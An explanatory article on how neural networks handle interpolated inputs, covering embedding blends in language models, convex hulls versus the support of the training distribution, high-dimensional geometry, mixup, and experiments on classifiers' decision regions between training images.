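# How neural networks handle inputs that lie between training points, and how this is tested

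## What does it mean for an input to lie between training points?

An interpolated input is an input to a neural network made by blending two or more others. The originals may be photographs, words or vectors from deep inside the network, and the blend lies between them without necessarily resembling any of them. A language model first converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. For example, a researcher can average the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas" number by number and put the result where the noun should go in the question "Are ___ red?" Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on several open models in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*. As the blend shifted from apples towards bananas, the output of one model, Llama 3, moved smoothly from "yes" to "no".

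It is hard to say what the output at the halfway point should have been. The averaged vector is not the embedding of any word, so no training text ever contained it, and there is no real apple-banana whose colour could be checked. Both "yes" and "no" are defensible, because the blend is half apple and half banana. An even split between the two answers might be a sensible expression of doubt or just a by-product of the averaging, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Other questions about the same blend are easier. Apples and bananas are both fruit, so most people would want a "yes" to "Are ___ a fruit?" at every point between them, and would count a "no" in the middle as a mistake even though the blend does not exist as a real object.

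The arithmetic of blending is short. Write a and b for the two originals, the endpoints, and λ for the mixing weight, which is the share of a in the blend. Linear interpolation is then

x = λa + (1 − λ)b, with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 1 the blend is a, at λ = 0 it is b, and at λ = 0.5 it is the midpoint. If a is (2, 0) and b is (0, 4), the blend at λ = 0.75 is (1.5, 1). With more than two endpoints, each gets its own non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1. Vectors along a straight line between two endpoints can be unusually short. For example, the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.71. Spherical interpolation avoids this by following an arc, so that the length stays the same. In machine learning, "interpolation" can also mean fitting the training data with no training error, which is a different subject, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021)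 point out in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*.

### A ring of dots

Whether a blend counts as familiar depends on where the training data lie, which can be described in several ways. Suppose each training example is a pair of numbers, plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper, and the dots form a thin ring of radius 1 around an empty middle.

The training distribution is the probability distribution the dots are drawn from. It assigns high probability to the ring and almost none to the rest of the sheet. Its support is the region where the probability is not negligible, which here is the stained band. If the stain had two dark blotches with almost nothing between them, each blotch would be a mode, a separate region of high probability. In real data, a mode might correspond to one kind of object.

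The data manifold is the curve that the band follows. The sheet of paper has two dimensions, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate a dot on the ring. Photographs have millions of coordinates, yet a random grid of pixels almost always looks like static. Researchers commonly picture the recognisable photographs as a thin curved surface in a vast space of static. This picture does not suit every kind of data. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), statistical tests on the embeddings of several open language models, including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, reject the hypothesis for dozens of tokens, including ordinary words such as "Georgia" and "relations".

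A rubber band stretched around all the dots would enclose the whole disc, including the empty middle. That disc is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) specifies that the weights must sum to 1, as in the blending formula. Every blend of training points therefore lies inside the hull, and being inside the hull means only that a point is such a blend.

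The ring makes the difference easy to see. Two dots 30 degrees apart have a midpoint 0.97 from the centre, which is still on the stain or very near it. For dots 90 degrees apart the midpoint is 0.71 from the centre, on clean paper. For dots on opposite sides the midpoint is the centre itself, as far from the ring as a blend can get. All these midpoints are inside the hull, but only the first looks like something the training distribution would have produced. (Spherical interpolation between the same dots would walk round the ring and never leave it, though few real datasets are so obliging.)

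An input is out-of-distribution, or OOD, if the training distribution would produce it with negligible probability. On the sheet, that means any clean paper, whether inside or outside the ring. Usage varies a good deal. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty, notes that some people reserve the term for entirely new classes of object, while others include changes of style or context. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) addresses a stricter condition, in which test inputs come from regions where the training density is exactly zero. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, a review by Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) of machine learning for simulating atoms, presents both geometrical and statistical ways of separating in-distribution from OOD inputs.

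The convex hull test can also err in the other direction. A new point from the same distribution as the training data may fall just outside the hull of the training points. Researchers dispute how often this happens with real data. Balestriero and colleagues say it nearly always does, while Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, finds that most test data fall inside the hull at a network's last hidden layer.

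Confusing the hull with the support leads to contradictory descriptions of the same input. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) feed a language model weighted averages of token embeddings while it reasons. They call these averages out-of-distribution and warn that the model can collapse into repetition if the process runs too long. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) study the same averages, arguing that they lie "within the manifold" of the model's inputs because they are convex combinations. But a convex combination is only guaranteed to lie inside the hull, and it can fall outside the support, as the centre of the ring does.

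For embeddings, the gap is about as wide as it could be. Marro and colleagues observe that the valid embeddings are a finite set, with one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. The support at any single position in a sentence is therefore a set of isolated points, and a true blend will almost always fall between them. Zhang and colleagues are right about the definition, at least for a model trained only on whole tokens, but this doesn't establish how much harm blending does.

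### Four places to blend

The raw input is the easiest place to blend two training examples, because it requires no access to the classifier's workings. For example, anyone with an image editor can average two photographs pixel by pixel and give the result to a classifier. Developers blend inputs in bulk during training, a technique called mixup, to help the network generalise better. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) describes mixup as blending pairs of training inputs and blending their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labelled "70% cat, 30% dog".

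Mixup can give a blend a label that conflicts with the label of real data. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) named this weakness manifold intrusion. Suppose the inputs 1 and 3 both belong to class A and the input 2 belongs to class B. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is 2, but mixup would label it A.

Words can't be averaged directly the way pixels can, so they have to be blended at the input embedding, after the model has turned them into vectors. This requires software that accepts vectors in place of tokens. Marro and colleagues used the Hugging Face library, a common tool for running open models, which does so without modification. Anyone who can download a model's weights can therefore blend "apple" and "banana", but someone using a chat window can't, because the system turns whatever they type into whole tokens.

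Applications blend embeddings to keep information that ordinary text generation discards. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, but the system picks one token and drops the rest. Soft Thinking keeps them by feeding back the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoTS*, worry that a long run of such averages makes the model drift, so they blend the chosen token's embedding with an average of the leading candidates' embeddings. The weight of that average is the second-highest probability divided by the sum of the top two. It grows as the two probabilities get closer, but the chosen token always keeps at least half the weight. If the top two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the average gets 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25 and the chosen token gets 0.75.

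Some developers train models on blended embeddings. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) mixes the correct token's embedding with a weighted average of others during training only, and *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to reasoning that consists of blended tokens. Once a model has trained on blends, blends of that kind are part of its training distribution and are no longer "out-of-distribution". The same is true of mixed inputs for a classifier trained with mixup.

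Image generators offer a third place to blend examples, the latent code, which is the vector from which a generative model produces its output. When the codes of two faces are blended, the generator should produce one new face from the result rather than two faces overlaid. This requires control over the generator's input vector, which people running their own copy have and users of a service that accepts only text prompts generally do not. Artists and designers use such blends to morph one picture into another. Researchers use them to test whether a generator has learned something about the space around its training examples or has mostly stored the examples.

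The last place is an internal activation, a vector that the network computes on its way from input to output. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the running vector passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. To blend activations, one runs the network on both endpoints, stops it partway, replaces the vector with the mixture, and lets the computation continue. Only the developer or someone else with the weights can do this. Researchers usually do it to learn what the vectors encode. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that altered internal activations to change the outcome of a model's reasoning.

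Results from one of these places do not carry over to another, because the network between them is not linear. Take a single unit that outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, with endpoints −1 and 1. Averaging the two inputs gives 0, for which the unit outputs 0, but averaging the unit's outputs at the endpoints, 0 and 1, gives 0.5. A large network has many such units in sequence. Vectors from different places also may not be interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues note that in models above about 7 billion parameters, the hidden states and the input embeddings typically occupy different spaces.

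### Three meanings of "reliable"

Reliability on blends may mean giving correct answers, which makes sense only with a test oracle, a source of right answers for comparison. An oracle can exist even when the blends themselves mean nothing in particular. For example, a maths problem has a known solution regardless of which vectors the model processed while solving it. Yu and colleagues scored the Soft Thinking method this way on six sets of problems, and the outcome depended on the model. On Qwen3.5-9B, average accuracy was 78.04%, against 76.27% for ordinary sampling. On Gemma-4-12B-IT, it was 70.21% against 81.85%. The comparison used one random seed, and a single problem from the smallest sets moves the average by more than half a point, so the gain on Qwen may be noise, but the loss on Gemma is far too large to explain that way.

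When an input has no right answer, it is reasonable to want the model to be uncertain, with low confidence or probability spread over several outputs. Grasselli and colleagues ask that uncertainty estimates remain dependable outside the domain of the training data, where they are most needed. The standard check is calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration can't be computed for the colour of an apple-banana, because no answer counts as correct.

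Another possible requirement is that the output change predictably along the path, such as steadily or in a single switch at a known point, so that a person who knows the outputs at both endpoints could roughly predict what happens between them. Testing this requires no oracle. Marro and colleagues measure one version of it, smoothness, by dividing the steepest change in the output anywhere along the path by the output's total range. With λ running from 0 to 1, a perfectly even change scores 1, while a jump within a single one of their 40 steps would score about 40. A model can do well on this measure even if its output is wrong at every point along the path.

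Wu and colleagues found that a model's response to blended tokens can be predictable even when blending makes its answers less accurate. Over nearly a million reasoning steps, they gave QwQ-32B a blend of tokens, then only the token with the largest weight in that blend, and compared its predictions for the next token. The two predictions were almost identical in most cases, whereas the second-heaviest token on its own usually led to a quite different prediction. So anyone who knows which token has the most weight can predict most of what the model will do. Yet across eight benchmarks, blending scored below ordinary sampling on average in all three models they tried: 72.13% against 78.50% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 80.06% against 82.35% for QwQ-32B, and 79.21% against 82.99% for Skywork-OR1-32B.

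Zhang and colleagues had reported gains from the same method, and the two teams' results differ even on the same tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, QwQ-32B with blended tokens scored 67.17% in Zhang's study and 59.60% in the later one, though the teams' scores for ordinary sampling were within two points of each other. The loss of accuracy may therefore depend on details of the set-up that can't be seen from either team's average.

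## Does being between training points make an input in-distribution?

The convex hull of the training points doesn't mark the limits of what a network can handle. If it did, interpolated inputs would never cause trouble, because every blend of training points lies inside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as predicting on points inside the hull and extrapolation as predicting on points outside it. In 2021, Balestriero and colleagues used the same definition to attack the common belief that networks do well when they interpolate and badly when they extrapolate. They argued that even an ordinary new input almost never falls inside the hull when the data has more than about 100 dimensions. Image classifiers are still accurate on such inputs, so being outside the hull can't be what makes a network fail.

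### Why new data fall outside the hull

A point is outside the convex hull of the training data if it lies farther in some direction than every training point. A space with hundreds of dimensions has so many more directions than a plane that almost every new point is farther out than all the training points in at least one of them.

The effect is easy to calculate for random vectors. Suppose each of a vector's d coordinates is an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so the length is close to √d. When N training vectors are projected onto the direction of a new vector, each projection is a single draw from the same bell curve, and the largest is about √(2 ln N). With d = 512 and a million training vectors, the new vector has length 22.6 but the largest projection is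 only about 5.3, so the new vector almost certainly lies outside the training vectors' convex hull. The two values become equal when N is about e^(d/2). Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022), in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes*, prove that the hull contains almost none of the distribution when N is well below this threshold and almost all of it when N is well above.

The threshold depends on the distribution. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) cites earlier theorems that put it at about 2.14^d points when they are spread evenly through a cube, and about d^(d/2) when they are spread evenly through a ball. At d = 100, that is roughly 10^33 points for the cube and 10^100 for the ball, compared with 5 × 10^21 for the Gaussian. These figures are rough because the formulas are exact only as d grows without limit, but no dataset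 comes near them. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about a million training images.

Balestriero and colleagues mistakenly give a much smaller threshold for the ball, 2^(d/2)/d, or about 10^13 at d = 100. That is close to the number of points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others. The correct threshold makes their case stronger.

Photographs may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, but the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data. The ring of dots, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but the smallest flat space containing it is two-dimensional. Balestriero and colleagues tested the effect of dimension with simulated data. When they drew points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through d dimensions, the number of points needed still grew exponentially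 with d. When they drew Gaussian points from a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, enlarging the surrounding space made no difference.

They then tested real images from ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). For each dataset, they computed the share of test images inside the hull of the training images, using either a central patch or a shrunken, smoothed copy of each image. The share fell exponentially as they included more pixel values, and became negligible well before the inputs reached the size of whole images. Their largest patches held only 147 values, less than 1% of an ImageNet picture.

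Features from a trained network gave similar results. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected coordinates from the 512-number embeddings of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. With 10 coordinates, 90% to 95% of test images were inside the hull, depending on the dataset. With 30, the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

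Test images outside the convex hull of the training set can still be close to it, though. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) measured these distances for CIFAR-10. The farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. By comparison, two training images were 4,838 units apart on average, and the hull's diameter was 13,621 units. Random points would have been much farther from the hull than the test images were.

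These results show that hull membership can't explain why classifiers succeed on ordinary test images. They don't show that networks cope with unfamiliar data, because the "extrapolation" in these tests is to images from the same source as the training set. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the field needs a better geometrical definition.

### The reply from low-dimensional representations

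Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the mathematics but thinks Balestriero and colleagues looked for the hull in the wrong space. His simplest example has a stimulus that varies along a line and two neurons, each with a bell-shaped response. The training set is two points on the line, and the test set is everything between them. On the line, all the test points are inside the hull. But if we plot each stimulus as a pair of neural responses, the test points trace a curve, while the hull of the two training points is the straight segment joining the curve's ends, so every test point is outside the hull.

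For example, suppose two neurons have bell-shaped response curves with height 1 and standard deviation 1, one centered at 0 and the other at 1, and the training points are also 0 and 1. The response pairs at the training points are (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1). The stimulus at 0.5 produces (0.88, 0.88), but the midpoint of the straight segment between the two training pairs is (0.80, 0.80).

To look for such a hidden line in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 activations of the last hidden layer. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the input from them. He put the reconstructed activations back into the frozen classifier and checked whether it was still as accurate, which would mean that those few numbers contained the information it needed. Eight numbers were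 enough, and sometimes four, and the better classifiers needed fewer. In these small spaces, the vast majority of test points were inside the hull of the training points.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because tens of thousands of training points will enclose most new points in four or eight dimensions almost regardless of what the dimensions represent. Balestriero and colleagues found the same with 10 random coordinates. The two sets of measurements agree fairly well where they overlap. Bonnasse-Gahot found about half of the test points inside with a bottleneck of 16, and Balestriero and colleagues found between 21% and 52% inside with 20 coordinates of the trained network. Bonnasse-Gahot's more important finding is that the classifier needs so few numbers. The finding fits the manifold hypothesis, but his evidence comes from small networks on two easy datasets. Wang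 (2025), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, remarks that people routinely invoke this hypothesis but rarely offer a probabilistic explanation for it.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, since most predictions can be outside the hull of the raw data and still be close to interpolation along the manifold. The same test image can therefore count as outside or inside depending on the coordinates, which is a serious defect in a definition meant to tell us whether an input is familiar.

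### Inside the hull and still out-of-distribution

The two-neuron example also shows that a response inside the hull may not correspond to any stimulus. Averaging the two training responses gives (0.80, 0.80), which is inside the hull by construction. No stimulus on the line produces this response, because the two neurons respond equally only at 0.5, where both responses are 0.88. Blending activations inside a network can likewise create a vector that no input would produce.

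This problem also arises in other fields. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to pesticide mixtures, uses a seven-dimensional hull to check for extrapolation, but warns that regions inside the hull may have little or no support in the data.

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, show what a network may do in such a region with about the simplest experiment possible. They trained 100 small networks, identical except for the random seed, to classify a single number. The input was always exactly 0 (class 0) or exactly 1 (class 1). All the networks learned this perfectly well, but between 0 and 1 each behaved differently. At 0.5, the prediction depended heavily on the seed. (Such disagreement can itself serve as a warning sign of an unfamiliar input.)

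The hull of the training data here is the whole interval from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is interpolation under the hull definition. Müller and colleagues call it extrapolation because they use the word for inputs that have zero probability under the training distribution. They argue that training pushes a network towards the true probability of each class given the input, which is the probability of seeing that input and class together divided by the probability of seeing the input. At 0.5 both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Training favors no particular answer there, and the network's output depends on its design and random starting point.

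They then repeated the training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the inputs, and the networks became much more predictable over the whole interval. With noise, every input has some probability under both classes and the ratio is defined everywhere. Working it out for two equally common classes gives

P(class 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))).

The correct probability of class 1 is thus 0.7% at x = 0.45, 50% at 0.5 and 99.3% at 0.55. The networks still saw very little data in the middle, since only about 3 training inputs in 100,000 would land within 0.1 of the midpoint. That is about one input in every 30 batches of 1,024, the batch size Müller and colleagues used. The interval was inside the hull both times, but the training distribution between the endpoints had changed.

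The networks in this experiment take only one number as input, so the results don't show how large the disagreement would be in an image classifier. They do refute the general claim that a network's behaviour is predictable whenever the input is inside the hull.

### Why midpoints are too short

Müller and colleagues created the one-dimensional gap between 0 and 1 by leaving that interval out of the training data. In high dimensions, the midpoint between two training points can be out-of-distribution even when the training data form a single smooth cloud with no gap.

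If a and b are independent standard Gaussian vectors with d = 512, the squared length of each has mean d and variance 2d. Each vector's length is therefore typically about √512, or 22.6, with a standard deviation of about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.7, whatever the dimension. Nearly all such vectors lie in a thin shell around that radius. Brazitikos and colleagues state that, in general, the probability that the length differs from √d by more than any fixed percentage shrinks exponentially as d grows.

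Each coordinate of the midpoint (a + b)/2 is the average of two independent draws, so its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The squared length of the midpoint is therefore about d/2 = 256, and its length is about 16, which is 6.6, or about nine standard deviations, below the typical length. With a mixing weight of λ, the variance is λ² + (1 − λ)² and the length is about √(d(λ² + (1 − λ)²)). Even a blend of 90% a and 10% b has a length of only about 20.5, roughly three standard deviations below the typical length.

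The midpoint has a higher probability density than either endpoint. Gaussian density falls off from the centre as e^(−|x|²/2), where |x| is the vector's length, so it is e^128 times higher at the midpoint. But the volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r^(d−1), so the shell at 16 has only about e^(−177) times the volume of the shell at 22.6. Multiplying the two factors shows that a sample is about e^(−49) times as likely to fall in the shell at 16 as in the shell at 22.6, which is less than one part in 10^21. A detector based only on density would score the midpoint as more normal than real data, although the distribution would essentially never produce a vector that short.

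With a training set of a million such vectors, a new vector from the same distribution is almost certainly outside the hull, so the hull test would label it out-of-distribution even though nothing about it is unusual. The test would label the midpoint of two training vectors in-distribution, because the midpoint is always inside the hull, even though it is nine standard deviations shorter than average.

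How short the midpoint is depends on the angle between the endpoints. If both have length r and the angle between them is θ, then

|(a + b)/2|² = (r² + r² + 2r² cos θ)/4 = r²(1 + cos θ)/2,

so the midpoint has length r√((1 + cos θ)/2). For perpendicular endpoints the cosine is 0, which gives the familiar 0.71r. Independent Gaussian vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, since their cosine has a standard deviation of only about 0.04, and the formula duly turns 22.6 into 16. For a cosine of 0.9 the midpoint has length √0.95 r, or 0.97r. If r is 22.6, that is a loss of about 0.6, less than one standard deviation, and nobody could pick out the midpoint by its length.

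Whether a straight-line blend is too short therefore depends on the vectors, so it needs checking in each case. When the blend is too short, spherical interpolation is a common remedy. But a vector of normal length can still be out of distribution, because it may point in a direction that real data never take. And a short length does no harm if the network first rescales its inputs to a standard length.

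### Which meaning of "between" predicts behaviour

Bonnasse-Gahot tested whether being inside the hull predicts accuracy. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half of the test points were inside the hull and half outside. He fitted a statistical model that predicted whether the classifier would be right about each test point from whether the point was inside the hull and how far it was from the nearest training point. Distance was the stronger predictor. Points outside the hull but near a training point were likely to be classified correctly, while points inside it became more error-prone the farther they were from any training point. Being inside the hull helped in some of his set-ups, but not reliably. The distance result did not hold for some measures of distance in the simpler networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway.

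An input's closeness to the training data should be judged in the network's features. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) examines a network trained without the digits 5 to 9. A handwritten 7 can look a lot like a 1, which was in the training data, but the 7s did not form their own cluster in the network's features. Predictions were inaccurate even for new inputs close to the training distribution and got worse farther away.

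Distance is also a particularly weak test for interpolated inputs, because a blend is close to its endpoints by construction. In the Gaussian example, the midpoint is 16 units from each endpoint, whereas a fresh vector is typically 32 units from any given training vector and about 28 from the nearest of a million. Judged by distance alone, the midpoint would look more familiar than real data. Bonnasse-Gahot's result is about real test images and may not carry over to blends.

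A blend is best judged by whether the training distribution would have produced anything like it. The networks trained on 0 and 1 behaved as this criterion predicts, both with noise and without. The criterion has no sharp cutoff. Müller and colleagues also trained transformers to continue a function from a handful of example points, and the predictions got worse as the examples became less probable, well before the probability reached zero. When the examples were sufficiently improbable, the model did something like copying the nearest one. The network's design also matters. If its output doesn't change when an image is shifted sideways, its output on a shifted image is just as predictable even if that image is absent from the training data.

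## What do image classifiers predict between two training images?

On the straight line from a photograph of a cat to a photograph of a dog, a classifier might switch once from "cat" to "dog", or pass through "frog" on the way. Müller and colleagues trained networks only on 0 and 1 and showed that correct answers at both ends don't determine the outputs in between. Those networks took a single number as input, whereas an image classifier takes hundreds or thousands and usually trains on tens of thousands of images, which may constrain it more. Most of the measurements are dated, since they were made from 2017 to 2022 and many use small networks, but one from 2026 covers larger classifiers.

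### The line in theory

The mathematics is simplest for extremely wide networks. In that case, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, explains, the average prediction over many random starting points is a weighted combination of the training labels. The weights come from a kernel, a function K that measures how closely the network's responses to two inputs are tied together. Suppose the training set is just two images, a and b, with the same length as vectors. By symmetry, both labels get the same weight at the midpoint m:

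weight = K(m, a) / (K(a, a) + K(a, b)).

At the midpoint between two images labeled +1 and −1, the labels cancel, so the prediction is 0 and the classifier changes its answer there. If both labels are +1, the prediction at the midpoint is twice the weight on each label, and this total need not be 1.

For example, suppose a network has one very wide layer of random ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and training changes only the output weights. If a and b are perpendicular and both have the label +1, the network predicts 0.81 at the midpoint. If they are 30 degrees apart, it predicts 0.994. The prediction falls below 1 because the midpoint is shorter than a and b, and this network's output is proportional to the length of its input. A spherical blend of the perpendicular images, which keeps the full length, would give 1.15.

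The textbook's general result is that the curve of predictions between two training inputs approaches a straight line as the inputs get closer. Its curvature shrinks with the square of their separation, and the variation between randomly initialised networks shrinks even faster. This result applies only loosely to photographs, because two photographs are rarely close together and the labels of thousands of other training images also have some weight in the prediction.

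In an ordinary finite-width network built from ReLU units, each unit is either on or off at every point along any line, where λ marks the position. Salman, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks*, point out that switching a unit off has the same effect as setting one row of a weight matrix to zero. Until some unit switches, the network therefore multiplies its input by one fixed matrix, and the score for each class is a straight line in λ. When a unit switches, the line bends but doesn't jump.

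Two bends are enough to produce a frog between a cat and a dog. Let λ be the share of the cat image, and suppose the scores are

cat = 2λ − 1,
dog = 1 − 2λ,
frog = −0.5 + 4·ReLU(λ − 0.3) − 8·ReLU(λ − 0.5).

The network classifies the cat image (λ = 1) correctly, with scores of 1 for cat, −1 for dog and −1.7 for frog. It also classifies the dog image (λ = 0) correctly. But at the midpoint, cat and dog both score 0 and frog scores 0.3, and frog has the highest score for all λ between 0.45 and 0.55.

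If no unit switches on or off along the straight line between two images, each class's score changes linearly along that line. A class that scores highest at both images then scores highest everywhere between them, so if the two images have the same predicted label, every point between them has it too. Many newer classifiers, including most vision transformers, use smoother units, so this argument doesn't apply to them exactly.

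### Why a pixel blend of two cats is not a cat

A pixel records the brightness at a fixed place in the frame, so averaging two images pixel by pixel does not line up the objects in them. Suppose each image is a row of nine pixels with one bright dot, at position 3 in the first image and position 7 in the second. Their average has two half-bright dots, at 3 and 7. Position 5 is dark in both images, so it stays dark in the average, although a person asked for something in between would probably draw a single dot there.

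The same happens with two cat images. Their average looks like a double exposure, with one cat's ear showing through the other's back, and photographs don't normally look like that. The blend also looks washed out. If the two images have equal contrast and their pixels are uncorrelated, the midpoint has only 71% of that contrast, for the same reason that the midpoint of two equally long perpendicular vectors is shorter than either vector.

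Averaging distorts handwritten digits less because they are centred and have similar shapes, so the average of two 1s may still look like a slightly blurred 1. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) used this difference to compare paths nearer to and farther from real data, but cautioned that it may not hold for more complex datasets.

A blend of two cat images contains only cats, so "cat" is still a sensible label. When a cat image is blended with a dog image, either label is defensible near the middle, but "frog" is a mistake. It therefore makes sense to look at same-class and different-class pairs separately.

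### Two images of the same class

When two images have the same predicted label, most of their blends keep it. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, on images it had not been trained on. They used random weights to blend images that the network gave the same label. Blends of two images kept the label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually lost it. Along one straight line that they plotted, the predicted label changed to four other classes before returning to the original one.

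Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, checked the whole line between two images instead of a single blend. Their network distinguished only ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers computed from each image, and classified 84% of the test images correctly. They drew a line between every pair of correctly classified test ships, and 89% of the lines stayed in the "ship" class from end to end. This 89% isn't comparable to the CaffeNet percentage. Keeping one label along a whole line is harder than keeping it at one point, but this network could give only one wrong label, while CaffeNet could give 999.

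An experiment by Salman and colleagues suggests that a constant label between two training images is not good evidence that a network has learned what the class has in common. They trained small ReLU networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, either with the correct labels or with labels assigned at random. Both kinds of network learned their training labels almost perfectly, but on new digits the networks trained on correct labels were right about 90% of the time and those trained on random labels about 10%, which is chance. The researchers then took pairs of training images with the same label and measured how far the predicted label stayed constant along the line through them, continuing past each image by up to the distance between the two. The results were nearly the same for correct and random labels, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

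A network can therefore predict "5" at every point on the line from an image of a 3 to an image of an 8 if both were labelled "5" in training. Salman and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions. In a space of 784 pixel values, the line between two images rarely passes close to a third, so there is usually no nearby training image to change the prediction. They tested this explanation by shrinking the images to 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 pixels, which brings the lines closer to other training images. The stretches of constant prediction became shorter for random labels but barely changed for real ones. With two-dimensional data, the difference between real and random labels was very large.

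Blends of three images showed a difference between networks trained on correct labels and those trained on random labels, even at full size. Salman and colleagues formed triangles from images with the same label and followed the lines joining the midpoints of the sides. Along these lines, the predicted label stayed the same over much shorter distances in the networks trained on random labels. A constant prediction between two images of a class is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the class, and blends of three or more images are a better test.

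#### Routes around the gaps

If the straight line between two same-class images leaves the class, another path between them may still stay inside it. Fawzi and colleagues looked for such a path by testing the midpoint of the two images. If it had the wrong label, they made the smallest change they could find that restored the label. They then checked the two shorter lines from the altered midpoint to the endpoints, and repeated the procedure on any line that left the class. They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three set-ups and always found a path, usually an almost straight one.

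This is less reassuring than it sounds because, in two of the set-ups, one endpoint was a picture from another class, or random noise, that the researchers had altered slightly until the network gave it the desired label. An unbroken path from a puma to a patch of noise shows that the network's "puma" region is connected, but also that it contains much besides pumas. The step that restores a midpoint's label alters the image in much the same way.

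In 2026, Swaminathan and Akgün, in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026), extended the test to six ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers. They placed four images with the same predicted label at the corners of a square and filled the inside with blends. At a point with coordinates u and v, each between 0 and 1, the four weights are

(1 − u)(1 − v), u(1 − v), (1 − u)v and uv,

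so the centre of the square is a quarter of each image. They then checked the labels on a grid of at least 129 × 129 blends. They did this for 1,000 sets of four images per classifier, one for each ImageNet class.

| Classifier | Squares in which every checked blend kept the label |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% |
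| Swin-T | 41.5% |

Even the best classifier in the table predicted a different class somewhere in more than half of the squares, though most individual blends may still have kept their label. In a separate test with small networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, about 82% of the blends in a typical square had the right label. The share was only 7% for untrained networks, which the researchers had adjusted so that they didn't assign nearly every image to one class. Training therefore matters, although Salman and colleagues' results suggest that training on meaningless labels might be enough for pairs of images.

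The three newer designs did better than the three older ones, but Swaminathan and Akgün don't explain why and warn that this was not a controlled comparison. Each classifier had its own set of images, and rearranging the same four images around the square changed the outcome in about one class in five. The newer designs may have done better because the usual training recipes for Swin and ConvNeXt include blended images, but Swaminathan and Akgün did not test this.

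The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the regions have holes. A region can be in one piece and still have a hole, like the ring of dots, and then some loops can't shrink to a point without leaving the region. When a square of blends failed, they divided it into smaller squares and nudged any new corner with the wrong label until the label was right. This worked for all 6,000 sets of images. To check that the method could detect a hole, they ran it on an artificial region with a known one. It correctly failed when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level per pixel, on the usual 256-level scale, but missed holes half that size or smaller. The result is good evidence against large holes around the loops they tried, but it provides little evidence about unaltered blends, since most of the squares needed repairs.

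### Two images of different classes

In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) ran the most direct test of whether a network predicts a third class, such as "frog", for an input between a cat and a dog. They blended random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and counted a miss whenever the network predicted a class that belonged to neither image. About nine in ten random pairs have different classes, so the count mostly concerns those. A network trained the ordinary way had more misses than one of the same design trained on blends, and its output was more sensitive to small changes in the blended input. The comparison covers only two networks, and the one with fewer misses had trained on the same kind of blends used in the test.

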